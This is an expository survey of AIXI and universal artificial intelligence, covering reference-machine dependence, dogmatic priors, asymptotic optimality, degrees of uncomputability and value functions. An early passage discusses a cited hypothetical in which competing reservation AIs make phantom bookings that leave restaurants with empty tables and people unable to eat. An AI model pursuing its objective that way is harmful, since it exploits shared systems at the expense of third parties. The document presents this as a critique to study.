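Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that AI researchers treat the world as something that does not respond to the systems they build. They cite Legg and Hutter's paper as one place where three assumptions appear: the environment works the same way whatever policy the agent follows, conditions after deployment match those in training, and other agents are just more objects to predict.

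Trivedi and colleagues give the example of competing AI systems that make restaurant reservations. The systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Each system pursues its objective flawlessly, yet fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot eat out. In the usual formalism, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is fixed. But once a policy π is in use, other people and machines adapt to it, so the probability comes to depend on π. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in past behavior, the faster others change that behavior. Trivedi and colleagues use the term "solipsistic superintelligence" for what results when the approach of treating these probabilities as fixed is taken to its limit.

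*From AGI to ASI* replies that the class of all computable tasks includes changing environments and every computable cooperative task, so maximizing the Legg–Hutter score would not, in principle, produce a solipsistic agent. Joel Leibo is an author of both papers.

This reply succeeds against the first two assumptions. AIXI's hypotheses take the entire history of actions as input, so a restaurant that starts overbooking after a month of phantom bookings is one program whose output depends on those bookings. The same program could include thousands of customers and rival companies, all learning from one another. An agent that failed to anticipate their reactions would lose reward and so score lower.

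The third assumption remains. AIXI treats other agents as parts of the environment to predict, but it cannot represent a second AIXI even in that way. It will cooperate only when doing so increases its own expected reward.

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even perfect prediction would not be enough, because people affected by a decision need a way to contest it. An agent that imposes the outcome it has calculated takes this away, even if the calculation is correct. The reply does not address this point. But Trivedi and colleagues mainly criticize how developers train and test systems, and they explicitly set aside definitions such as universal intelligence. The two papers largely agree about practice. *From AGI to ASI* accepts that scoring AI systems on mostly static tasks will probably not produce a highly cooperative superintelligence.

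### Definition, upper bound and blueprint

Researchers use AIXI as a definition of intelligence, an upper bound on it, and a blueprint for building intelligent machines. An objection can rule out one of these uses without affecting another.

| Charge against AIXI | Definition | Upper bound | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its definition contains a contradiction | Fatal | Fatal | Removes the rationale, but working programs still work |
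| No computer can run it | Harmless | Harmless | Serious |
| It ignores the cost of its own computation | Disputed | Makes the bound loose | Serious |
| It cannot represent a world that contains it | Leaves out some abilities | Limits which machines the bound covers | Serious |
| Its optimality depends on the reference machine | Serious | Serious | Becomes a design choice |

Legg and Hutter defend an uncomputable definition of intelligence by comparing it to the definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity, which nobody can fully check. If mathematicians called a sequence random whenever it passed some fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter also deliberately leave out efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent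 than a human just because its brain was smaller. Several of the definitions they collected include limited resources, so this choice remains open to dispute.

Because AIXI is defined without limits on computation, its score is higher than any real machine could reach, but it is still a valid upper bound. The assumption that the agent is separate from its environment is a bigger problem. Hutter's theorem compares policies, which respond only to the history of actions and percepts. If heat corrupts a robot's memory, its next action depends on an event its sensors never detected, so the theorem does not directly apply to the robot.

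AIXI has had some success as a blueprint for building AI systems. MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI by combining a data-compression method with random sampling of possible futures, learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that training a large model to predict internet text may also approximate universal prediction, and that adding explicit planning would bring such a system closer to AIXI. The paper calls these arguments incomplete and acknowledges that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Limited computation and vulnerable hardware are serious problems when AIXI is used as a blueprint.

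The choice of reference machine is most damaging to the definition and the upper bound. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that it can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, but they knew of no elegant way to single out the right machine.

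## Does AIXI's optimality depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language?

AIXI weights each hypothesis by the length of its program, and that length depends on the reference machine. A program that takes 20 bits on one universal machine may take 20,000 on another. A theorem limits how much the choice of machine affects prediction, but there is no such theorem for action. A badly chosen machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

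### The invariance theorem

A Python program will run on a computer that only understands C if someone supplies a Python interpreter written in C. Universal machines are related in the same way. For any two of them, U and V, there is a fixed string p such that U, given p followed by any program s, does exactly what V does with s. If s is the shortest program for x on V, then p followed by s is a program for x on U, and so

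$$K_U(x)\;\le\;K_V(x)+\ell(p)$$

The interpreter p is the same for every x. An interpreter in the other direction gives the opposite bound, so by what is called the invariance theorem, the two machines' complexities for any string differ by at most a constant.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) derives the corresponding result for universal priors. If coin tosses supply U's program, they begin with the interpreter p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), and U then behaves like V. The prior probability of any x on U is therefore at least 2^(−ℓ(p)) times its probability on V. For deterministic sequences, a 1,000-bit interpreter raises the mistake bound by about 1,400, however long the sequence is. A bad enough choice of U can make this increase arbitrarily large, but it is always finite.

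The theorem is weaker than it sounds because, as Sterkenburg points out, the order of the choices matters. If we fix two machines and then consider ever longer sequences, the constant becomes negligible compared with the length. But if we fix the sequence first, we can find two machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount. For example, one machine might have the text of *Hamlet* built in as a one-bit program. Two universal priors also need not eventually agree on every sequence, though they do on data from a computable source, because both converge to the true probabilities.

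A predictor can recover from a bad choice of universal Turing machine because every new symbol tests every hypothesis, whatever the predictor expected. An agent gets less information because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

### An untested threat

In the earlier example, environment A (3 bits) pays 1 for Left and 0 for Right, and environment B (5 bits) pays 1 for Left and 3 for Right. Suppose we change the reference machine so that a third program, environment C, also fits and is only 1 bit long. In C, Left pays 1 until the agent first presses Right. That press and every action after it pay 0.

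The prior weights are now 1/8 for A, 1/32 for B and 1/2 for C. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 4/21, 1/21 and 16/21. With three steps left, pressing Left every time pays 3 in all three environments. Pressing Right first leads to a total of 2 in A, 9 in B and 0 in C, so it is worth

$$\tfrac{4}{21}\times 2+\tfrac{1}{21}\times 9+\tfrac{16}{21}\times 0=\tfrac{17}{21}\approx 0.81$$

With C, AIXI presses Left however long its lifetime is. Without C, it would try Right if its lifetime were long enough. With n steps remaining, pressing Left is worth n, while trying Right first is worth (7n − 4)/21, which is always less than a third of that.

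Every press of Left gives a reward of 1, as all three programs predicted, so the probabilities never change. If B is the true environment, AIXI receives 1 per step forever when it could receive 3. Its predictions are always correct, but it never learns whether C is true. Someone who watched another person press Right once and receive 3 would know that immediately.

### Dogmatic and indifferent priors

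Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the same thing can happen with any computable policy π in place of "always Left". They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the agent's first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They then form a new mixture:

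$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every computable environment still has a positive weight in ξ′, so it is a universal mixture by the usual definition. Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior dogmatic.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ fit the data equally well, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the value of any policy lies between 0 and 1. Departing from π has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same value in both. AIXI will therefore follow π as long as the expected value of doing so is greater than ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI will depart from π only if the expected value of following it has fallen to 1% of the maximum or less.

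This can make AIXI perform very badly at simple tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. Guessing at random would earn an average of 1/2 per bit, but AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π earns 1/3 and never changes its method. Given a row of slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine that sometimes pays. The construction works for Bayesian learning agents in general, although Leike and Hutter note an exception for ergodic Markov decision processes when the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. An agent can always recover from a mistake in such environments, so the hypothesis class contains nothing like C.

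The dogmatic machine can be similar to the original. Leike and Hutter calculate that an interpreter for the original machine takes at most about log₂(1/ε) bits on the dogmatic one, or 7 bits if ε is 0.01. A 7-bit interpreter would raise the bound on a predictor's mistakes by about ten, but the same change can determine everything AIXI does.

They also construct a machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. Suppose the agent has two actions and a lifetime of m steps. The new machine reads m extra bits before each program and swaps the agent's two actions at each step whose bit is 1. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the program receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent does. With one step left in the original example, Left and Right are both worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. AIXI's behavior then depends entirely on its rule for breaking ties.

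The indifference prior is easier to dismiss. It requires a machine on which every program is longer in bits than the agent's lifetime in steps, so an agent that lives for a million steps needs a machine with no programs shorter than a million bits. Extending the agent's lifetime also removes the effect.

### What happens to the score

The Legg–Hutter score, an agent's weighted average reward over computable environments, is also defined relative to a reference machine. Adding C to the earlier comparison reverses the ranking.

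| Policy | Average over A and B | Average over A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Always Right | 1.8 | 0.43 |
| Right first, then whichever action pays more | 3.4 | 0.81 |

The last policy is AIXI on the original machine, and "always Left" is AIXI on the machine with C. Each policy has the highest score under its own machine.

Leike and Hutter show that the difference can be as extreme as the score allows. For any AIXI, there is a simple environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the machine that defines the score gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, while policies that start with a different action score at least 1 − ε. If we instead fix that machine and choose AIXI's, a dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score as close as we like to the minimum. For any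 computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is also a machine that scores it within ε of the maximum.

Pareto optimality does not depend on the machine, but it is trivial when the class contains all computable environments, because every policy is then Pareto optimal. When A and B were the only environments, "always Right" was not Pareto optimal, because AIXI did as well in B and better in A. In the larger class, suppose a challenger to a policy π chooses a different action from π after some history. Some environment produces exactly that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever if it does not. The challenger does worse there, so it cannot do at least as well as π in every environment. In the example, AIXI tries Right, receives 0 and switches to Left, while "always Right" continues. "Always Right" therefore does better than AIXI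 in an environment that rewards only agents who press Right a second time, which is enough to stop AIXI from ruling it out as Pareto optimal.

The environment in this proof is computable even if π is not, because the environment's program only needs to contain one finite history and one action.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the reference machine.

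### Is this a problem of software and hardware?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, attributes these results to a mistake made throughout AI research. He writes an agent's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is its software, f₂ is the interpreter that runs it, and f₃ is the reality in which the agent pursues its goals. Performance depends on f₁ and f₂ together, so a claim that f₁ alone is optimal is subjective. Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism" because, in his view, AI researchers treat software as a mind separate from its hardware, much as Descartes thought that an immaterial mind acted on the body through the pineal gland.

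Bennett's alternative treats mind, body and environment as parts of one system. He fixes a finite vocabulary of statements about some part of the world, such as one computer, and defines a task by its inputs and correct outputs. A learner should choose the weakest policy that fits its examples, not the shortest. The weakest policy is the one compatible with the largest number of possible outcomes. Bennett argues that no other criterion lets a learner succeed with fewer examples, and that this gives an objective upper bound on intelligence.

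The diagnosis does not follow from the theorems. In AIXI's definition, the reference machine determines how much prior weight each hypothesis gets. It is not the hardware the agent runs on, and a dogmatic prior would mislead an agent with perfect hardware just as badly. Making the agent part of its environment would not determine what it should initially believe.

Bennett's bound also depends on a choice, since it holds for a fixed vocabulary and assumes that all tasks in that vocabulary are equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would attribute preferences to the environment. But equal weights are also a prior, and a different vocabulary would produce a different set of tasks to weight equally.

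### Natural machines and universal priors

The obvious reply is that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. In an ordinary programming language, a program that gives no reward after the agent departs from some policy is about as long as one that gives the maximum reward, so their effects on AIXI's decision would probably roughly cancel. A dogmatic machine instead assigns half of all the weight to the no-reward program. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines they construct are unnatural.

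It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require short interpreters between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid this by considering how likely universal machines are to simulate one another, given the lengths of their interpreters. If this simulation process settled into a stable distribution, it could be used to rank the machines. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stable distribution exists.

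Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the arbitrary choice either. Young proves that such averages give exactly the same class of priors as single universal machines, though he studies them for a different purpose, to model learning from a dataset. Averaging also requires a weight for each machine, so it replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of weights.

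Sterkenburg doubts that any prior deserves to be called universal. All of Solomonoff's priors converge to the truth on data from a computable source, but he argues that they do so because each gives some weight to every such source, not because they favor short programs. The same priors can also be defined without generating programs by fair coin tosses, in which case a program's probability no longer depends only on its length. If he is right, convergence gives no reason to prefer one measure of simplicity over another.

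This also weakens the defence that Solomonoff's prior is an ideal for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation so that the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone picks a machine, and arguing for a particular machine means arguing for particular assumptions about the world. He also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders can point to computable approximations when told that the prior is uncomputable, or to eventual convergence when told that it is arbitrary, but they cannot do both, because two approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

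Sterkenburg's argument counts against the claim that AIXI starts from no assumptions, but it is less damaging to AIXI as decision theory. On the usual Bayesian view, as he describes it, rationality requires coherent beliefs and correct updating but does not dictate the prior. AIXI then describes the best behavior given a prior, and this involves no contradiction. Leike and Hutter similarly call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence that may still serve as a gold standard. On this reading, "the most intelligent agent" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the machine.

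### A prior based on what the agent already knows

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) try to make the choice of programming language less arbitrary. They first explain why every learner needs a prior. Suppose an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. These observations fit 19^16 functions, with an equal number giving each of the 19 possible values at 0. We would guess f(x) = x, but the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 fits just as well and gives 9 at 0. Experience with earlier functions cannot justify our guess, because predicting the next function from previous ones is the same kind of problem.

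Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose to measure how accessible a hypothesis is to a particular observer. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who has memorized the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to specify it. An observer's "information vantage point" is everything the observer already has, from software to stored data.

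Formally, they give the reference machine a second tape, q, which contains all this information and which any program can read. They write the resulting prior as M^q. Let L be a predictor's total logarithmic loss on data x, which is the number of bits of surprise it accumulates. For a predictor with code p, they prove

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)$$

up to a constant that depends on the machine. The right side measures how much information p contains about the data beyond what is already in q. A predictor can therefore beat M^q by 50 bits only if its code contains about 50 bits of such information, as it would if someone had written next year's share prices into it. If a better programming language is available to the observer, its interpreter is already in q, and a program can call it with a short instruction. The choice of the underlying machine then matters much less.

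For prediction, this is a good answer to the charge that the prior is arbitrary, because it replaces an absolute notion of simplicity with facts about what an observer has available. But the theorem concerns a fixed sequence of data and holds only up to a constant number of bits, and a change of about 7 bits can be enough to make AIXI dogmatic. An agent with much background knowledge may have good reason to discount an environment like C, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

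### Guarantees that hold for any prior

One can also judge an agent by a standard that does not involve averaging. In an environment μ, let V* be the highest expected discounted reward available after the history so far, and let V^π be what policy π can expect. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, with probability 1,

$$V_\mu^{*}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

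It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Neither condition weights environments, so neither depends on a reference machine.

AIXI does not meet the strong condition. In the example with C, if B is true, it gives up 2 units of reward at every step forever. A better machine would not solve the problem in general. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee that the gap will eventually stay below ε, for any ε less than 1/4 of the maximum value. Leike and Hutter credit Laurent Orseau with a 2010 proof that AIXI fails even the weak condition, and they attribute the failure to discounting. Because later rewards count for less, long exploration is not worthwhile for the agent. It has to start exploiting its beliefs while they still come mostly from its prior, and it may never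 collect the data that would correct them.

Agents that explore more can do better. BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds periods of deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent and is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of reference machine.

Thompson sampling achieves something similar through chance. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the example with C, it would draw B with probability 1/21 each time, so it would try Right after about 21 draws on average. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected gap for Thompson sampling shrinks to zero in every environment of a countable class.

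Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, is model-free, meaning it does not represent its environment. It uses universal induction to predict how much reward it will collect over the next H steps after each possible action. It occasionally acts at random so that it keeps receiving data about the other actions. As its predictions become accurate, it comes close to choosing the best next action given how it will behave later. Kim and Lee show that when this is true at every step, the whole policy is close to optimal.

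For any tolerance ε, AIQI can provably be set up so that the gap eventually stays below ε with probability 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof's conditions allow at most one random decision in a thousand and require AIQI to predict about 66 steps ahead. Because AIQI never stops taking random actions, the gap does not shrink to zero.

The guarantee requires AIQI's hypothesis class to contain the true probabilities of its future rewards, a condition called a grain of truth. These probabilities depend on AIQI's own predictions. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult the oracle.

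AIQI also loses AIXI's ability to plan its own behavior from a record of someone else's. It may instead estimate what each action was worth when that person made all the later decisions, which can differ from what the action would be worth to an agent that chose well afterwards. AIXI uses such a record optimally in the long run whenever some policy can.

Asymptotic optimality has a serious weakness, because it compares an agent only with the best that is still possible. Suppose C is the true environment. Sooner or later AIQI will press Right at random and receive no reward from then on. No policy could do better after that point, so AIQI meets the standard. Leike and Hutter raise the same objection to weak asymptotic optimality, which an agent can achieve by entering a trap. They add that BayesExp must sometimes take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful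 or dangerous.

AIXI on the machine with C would press Left and keep earning 1 per step. It does better than AIQI if C is true and worse if B is true. Whether an agent should risk pressing Right depends on how likely each environment is, and for an agent that has only ever pressed Left, those probabilities depend on the prior.

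## Is AIXI well defined if no computer can run it?

An arbitrary prior weakens the claim that AIXI is optimal. A more basic objection is that no such agent exists, either because the definition contradicts itself or because nothing could ever carry it out. We can test this objection by fixing a reference machine and a finite lifetime, then checking each part of the formula.

With a finite horizon and finite sets of actions and percepts, there are finitely many possible histories. For each one, a given program either prints those percepts in response to those actions or does not, whether or not anyone can find out which. The weights of the programs that print them add up to a definite number between 0 and 1. Each expected reward is a finite sum built from such numbers, so at least one action has the highest expected reward, and the dictionary rule breaks any tie. For an infinite horizon, Leike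 and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite a theorem that an optimal policy exists if rewards are bounded and the discount factors have a finite sum.

Every step uses only ordinary mathematics, so a contradiction in this definition would also be a contradiction in ordinary mathematics. Neither Leike and Hutter, who proved some of the most damaging theorems about AIXI, nor Sterkenburg, who rejects the idea of a universal predictor, derives a contradiction. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) verified many properties of Kolmogorov complexity, AIXI's measure of simplicity, with HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof. This work does not cover AIXI's planning.

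### Why no program can compute AIXI

In a limited sense, a computer can run AIXI. For any fixed lifetime m, AIXI's policy is a finite table of histories and actions, so some program contains that table and follows it. But no single program can produce the right table for every m it is given. The halting function is similar. For any one program, either "print 0" or "print 1" gives the right answer to whether it halts, but no program gives the right answer for all of them.

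The proof that AIXI is uncomputable derives a contradiction from the assumption that a program could compute AIXI's policy. Another program could then use it to run an environment μ that gives 0 reward for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and the maximum reward in every cycle after the agent first does something else. AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it gets 0 reward forever. It learns to predict this, and its estimate of its future reward falls towards zero.

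But μ also predicted all of those percepts with certainty, so its weight never falls below its initial value, say 2^(−20). Doing something else would earn the maximum in μ, so AIXI must estimate the value of doing so as at least 2^(−20) of the maximum, or about a millionth. Once AIXI's estimate for its own policy falls below that, the policy is no longer the best one, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

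The contradiction refutes the assumption that a program can compute AIXI. If no program can, then μ is not a computable environment, so AIXI's prior need not give it any weight and the contradiction no longer follows. AIXI would still do badly in μ, but that doesn't make AIXI impossible.

### Degrees of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks uncomputable problems by how many alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses it takes to state them. "Program p halts" means that there is a step at which p stops, so it needs one clause and is in the class Σ₁. Its denial, "at every step, p is still running", is in Π₁. "Program p goes on printing forever" means that for every n, there is a step at which p prints its nth symbol, so it needs two clauses and is in Π₂. Its denial is in Σ₂. Δₙ contains the problems that are in both Σₙ and Πₙ. Δ₁ is the class of computable problems, and Δ₂ is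 the class of limit computable ones, which a machine with a halting oracle could solve. Solving every problem in Δ₃ requires an oracle for the halting problem of machines that already have a halting oracle, and so on.

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because a model that no program can approach would be useless as a guide to practical research. Solomonoff's predictions meet this standard, but at least on some reference machines they no longer do if every program that gets stuck is removed from the prior. Finding those programs requires determining which programs print forever, which is a Π₂ question.

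### How ties make AIXI harder to compute

If AIXI has a finite lifetime, its expected rewards are limit computable too. The difficulty is choosing between actions whose expected rewards are equal. In the earlier example with two steps left, Left and Right are each worth exactly 2. A program that approximates these values might estimate Right at 1.9, then 2.01, then 1.999, getting closer to 2 each time but from either side. If the program reports whichever action currently has the higher estimate, it may keep changing its answer forever. If Right were worth 2.1, its estimate would eventually stay above Left's, and the program would settle on Right.

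Breaking ties by dictionary order doesn't help, because the program can never confirm that the two actions' values are equal. Leike and Hutter prove that choosing an exactly optimal action is at most one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than calculating the values. For a finite lifetime the values are Δ₂, so exact AIXI is at most Δ₃.

The extra level disappears if the agent may settle for slightly less than the best. Suppose a program keeps its current choice of action unless another looks better by more than 0.05. Once its estimates are accurate to within 0.01, every further switch gains at least 0.03 of real value, so there can only be finitely many switches. The action it settles on is at most 0.07 worse than the best one. Leike and Hutter get the same effect by rounding values to a grid. They show that for any ε above zero, some limit computable policy always has a value within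 ε of the optimum. An agent makes many choices, so the allowance for each has to be small enough that the losses add up to less than ε. The tolerance can also shrink to zero over time, and the agent's value then converges to the optimum.

The same relaxation works for some other agents. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a limit computable version of BayesExp, which adds periods of deliberate exploration.

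A limit computable policy can still be very hard to use, because nobody knows when the approximation has become good enough. *On the Computability of AIXI* illustrates this with an environment that shows the agent an encoded program. If the agent presses Left, it gets a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. If it presses Right, the environment runs the program and gives no reward until the program halts, then a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Right is therefore better exactly when the program halts. On a reference machine that gives this environment enough weight, the two actions always differ in value by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of the best solves the halting problem. Hutter's AIXItl is computable, but only because it limits the length and running time of the policies it considers.

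### Programs that stop answering

AIXI's prior includes many environment programs that may never return another percept, such as one that waits for another program to halt. Because of these programs, the prior is a semimeasure, meaning its probabilities can sum to less than one. A definition of AIXI must therefore specify how the missing probability affects the agent's expected reward, and two standard versions do this differently.

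The version that Hutter used for infinite horizons is called the iterative value function:

$$V=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_t\ldots e_m}\big[\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m\big]\;\nu(e_{1:m}\mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Here γ_k is the discount on a reward in cycle k, and Γ_t is the sum of all the discounts from cycle t onwards. The formula multiplies each reward by the probability of the whole history up to m, and m goes to infinity. A reward therefore counts only if the environment keeps producing percepts forever. The recursive value function multiplies each reward by the probability of the history up to the moment when that reward arrives:

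$$W=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\;\sum_{e_t\ldots e_k}\gamma_k r_k\;\nu(e_{1:k}\mid e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:k})$$

If no environment ever stops, V and W are equal. If one can stop, V may rank actions badly. Leike and Hutter describe a case in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and lets the environment continue forever without further reward. An agent that maximizes V takes the 0.01, so it is not maximizing expected reward in any ordinary sense. V does not count the reward of 1, because that history ends.

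The same mismatch occurs with a finite lifetime. Hutter's long formula for AIXI counts only programs that print every percept up to cycle m, so it ignores a program that would deliver a large reward and then get stuck. The shorter recursion for V(h) given earlier counts that reward. The two agree only if no program in the mixture gets stuck before cycle m.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example involving chance. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment has a 1/2 probability of stopping before giving the reward. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the recursive function gives a value of 1 for always taking action 1 and 2/3 for always taking action 2. Raising the reward for action 2 to 4 doubles its recursive value to 4/3, which makes it the better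 choice. Its iterative value stays at zero however large the reward is, because the environment is certain to stop eventually.

Leike and Hutter recommend the recursive function, mainly because it is easier to compute. If rewards are never negative, extending the horizon m can only increase W. The highest achievable W is then a fraction whose numerator and denominator a program can each approximate from below, so the fraction is limit computable. But V can fall as m grows, because more histories come to an end. The highest levels that each version of the agent can need are as follows.

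| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ (computable) |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ (limit computable) |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, iterative value | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, recursive value | Δ₃ | Δ₂ (limit computable) |

These are upper limits, and the proofs that AIXI is this hard to compute are less complete. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves that, with an infinite horizon and the iterative value function, even approximately optimal policies are not limit computable on certain reference machines. Its abstract omits these conditions and states that AIXI is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter also prove that exact AIXI with the recursive value function is uncomputable on every reference machine and as hard as the halting problem on some, but this leaves open whether it is limit computable.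 They do construct an environment in which ties make the exact policy not limit computable.

### What the missing probability means

Choosing the recursive function does not explain what the missing probability means. Take the toy machine from earlier, where one program prints 1s forever, another prints a single 1 and gets stuck, and each has weight 1/4. After a first 1, the predictor gives probability 1/2 to another 1 and probability 0 to a 0. One can read the missing half as a real chance that the sequence ends there. One can also treat it as ignorance, so that another 1 has probability at least 1/2 and a 0 has probability at most 1/2. Or one can rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, which makes another 1 certain.

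Wyeth and Hutter compare these readings because they want to replace AIXI's reward with a general utility function over histories. If histories can end, someone has to assign a utility to each unfinished history. If the missing probability represents ignorance, the agent needs a rule for acting on a set of probability distributions. For this they use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up to one. With ordinary discounted rewards, this gives the recursive value function again, but with more general utilities the two readings can give different results. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's actual chance of death. Sterkenburg adds that if the world might really end, a universal predictor should be able to represent that as another kind of observation, with no probability missing.

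"AIXI" refers to a small family of agents. To pick out a single one, we have to specify the reference machine, the horizon, the value function and a tie-breaking rule. Any consistent tie-breaking rule will do, because the choice doesn't affect expected reward under AIXI's own prior. These gaps make the definition incomplete, but filling them requires no new mathematics.

One variant may have a more serious fault. Hutter's 2005 book describes an alternative mixture of environments that can be understood as updating in advance on the actions the agent intends to take. After any history and next action, the probabilities such a mixture assigns to the possible next percepts must add up to at most one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) report in a footnote to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the alternative mixture violates this condition, but the result is unpublished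 and they give no proof. If they are right, the alternative is not a valid belief about environments, but the standard mixture is unaffected.

### Putnam's dilemma

AIXI is also meant to show what a universally intelligent method would look like, but there are separate arguments that no formal method can be universal. Putnam's diagonal argument, described earlier, is the best known. Sterkenburg presents it as a conflict between requiring a universal predictor to eventually learn every computable sequence and requiring the predictor itself to be computable.

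Laplace's rule of succession shows how they conflict. This predictor estimates the probability that the next symbol is 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of symbols so far + 2). Putnam's construction always appends a symbol to which the predictor assigns probability at most 1/2. Suppose it appends a 1 when both symbols have probability 1/2.

Laplace's rule initially gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first symbol is 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the next symbol is 0. That returns the probability to 1/2, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never learns it. A better predictor would learn to alternate, but the construction would then produce a more complicated sequence for it.

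Solomonoff avoided this by weakening the second requirement from computable to lower semicomputable. M meets the weaker requirement, but its predictions do not, and a second diagonal argument shows why.

Suppose a program could approximate the predictions from below. We could then build a sequence by feeding the predictor 1s until the program shows that it gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, inserting a 0, and repeating this forever. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that finishes with endless 1s is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The whole sequence is therefore computable too, but the predictor expects a 1 before each of its infinitely many 0s. It never learns the sequence, which is a contradiction, so no such program can exist.

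Weakening the requirement further, to limit computability, doesn't help either. Given a halting oracle, Putnam's original construction produces, for any limit computable predictor, a limit computable sequence that the predictor fails to learn. Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy and concludes that there is no universal prediction method. Anyone using a limit computable predictor would also have to decide when to stop improving each estimate and announce it. They could only follow a computable stopping rule, which would make the resulting predictions computable too, so Putnam's argument would apply to them.

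AIXI's incomputability is a strong objection to calling it a method, but it does not make the definition inconsistent. The definition drops the requirement that AIXI be computable and keeps the requirement that it learn how every computable environment responds to its behavior. Sterkenburg points out that dropping computability also undermines the reason for using semimeasures, because one could instead average over the computable probability measures. That mixture also learns every computable sequence, and its probabilities sum to one.

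### The box from space

Wei Dai has a different objection, which would apply even to an agent with unlimited computation. In the mailing list post *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines that aliens offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, at one question per hour. The aliens provide a free sample, and our best scientists can find no evidence against their claim.

A person would be very doubtful at first but might eventually believe the aliens. Solomonoff's prior contains only hypotheses that a program can generate, and no program can generate the answers of a true halting oracle. The hypothesis that the box is a halting oracle therefore starts with a probability of zero, and no number of successful tests can raise it.

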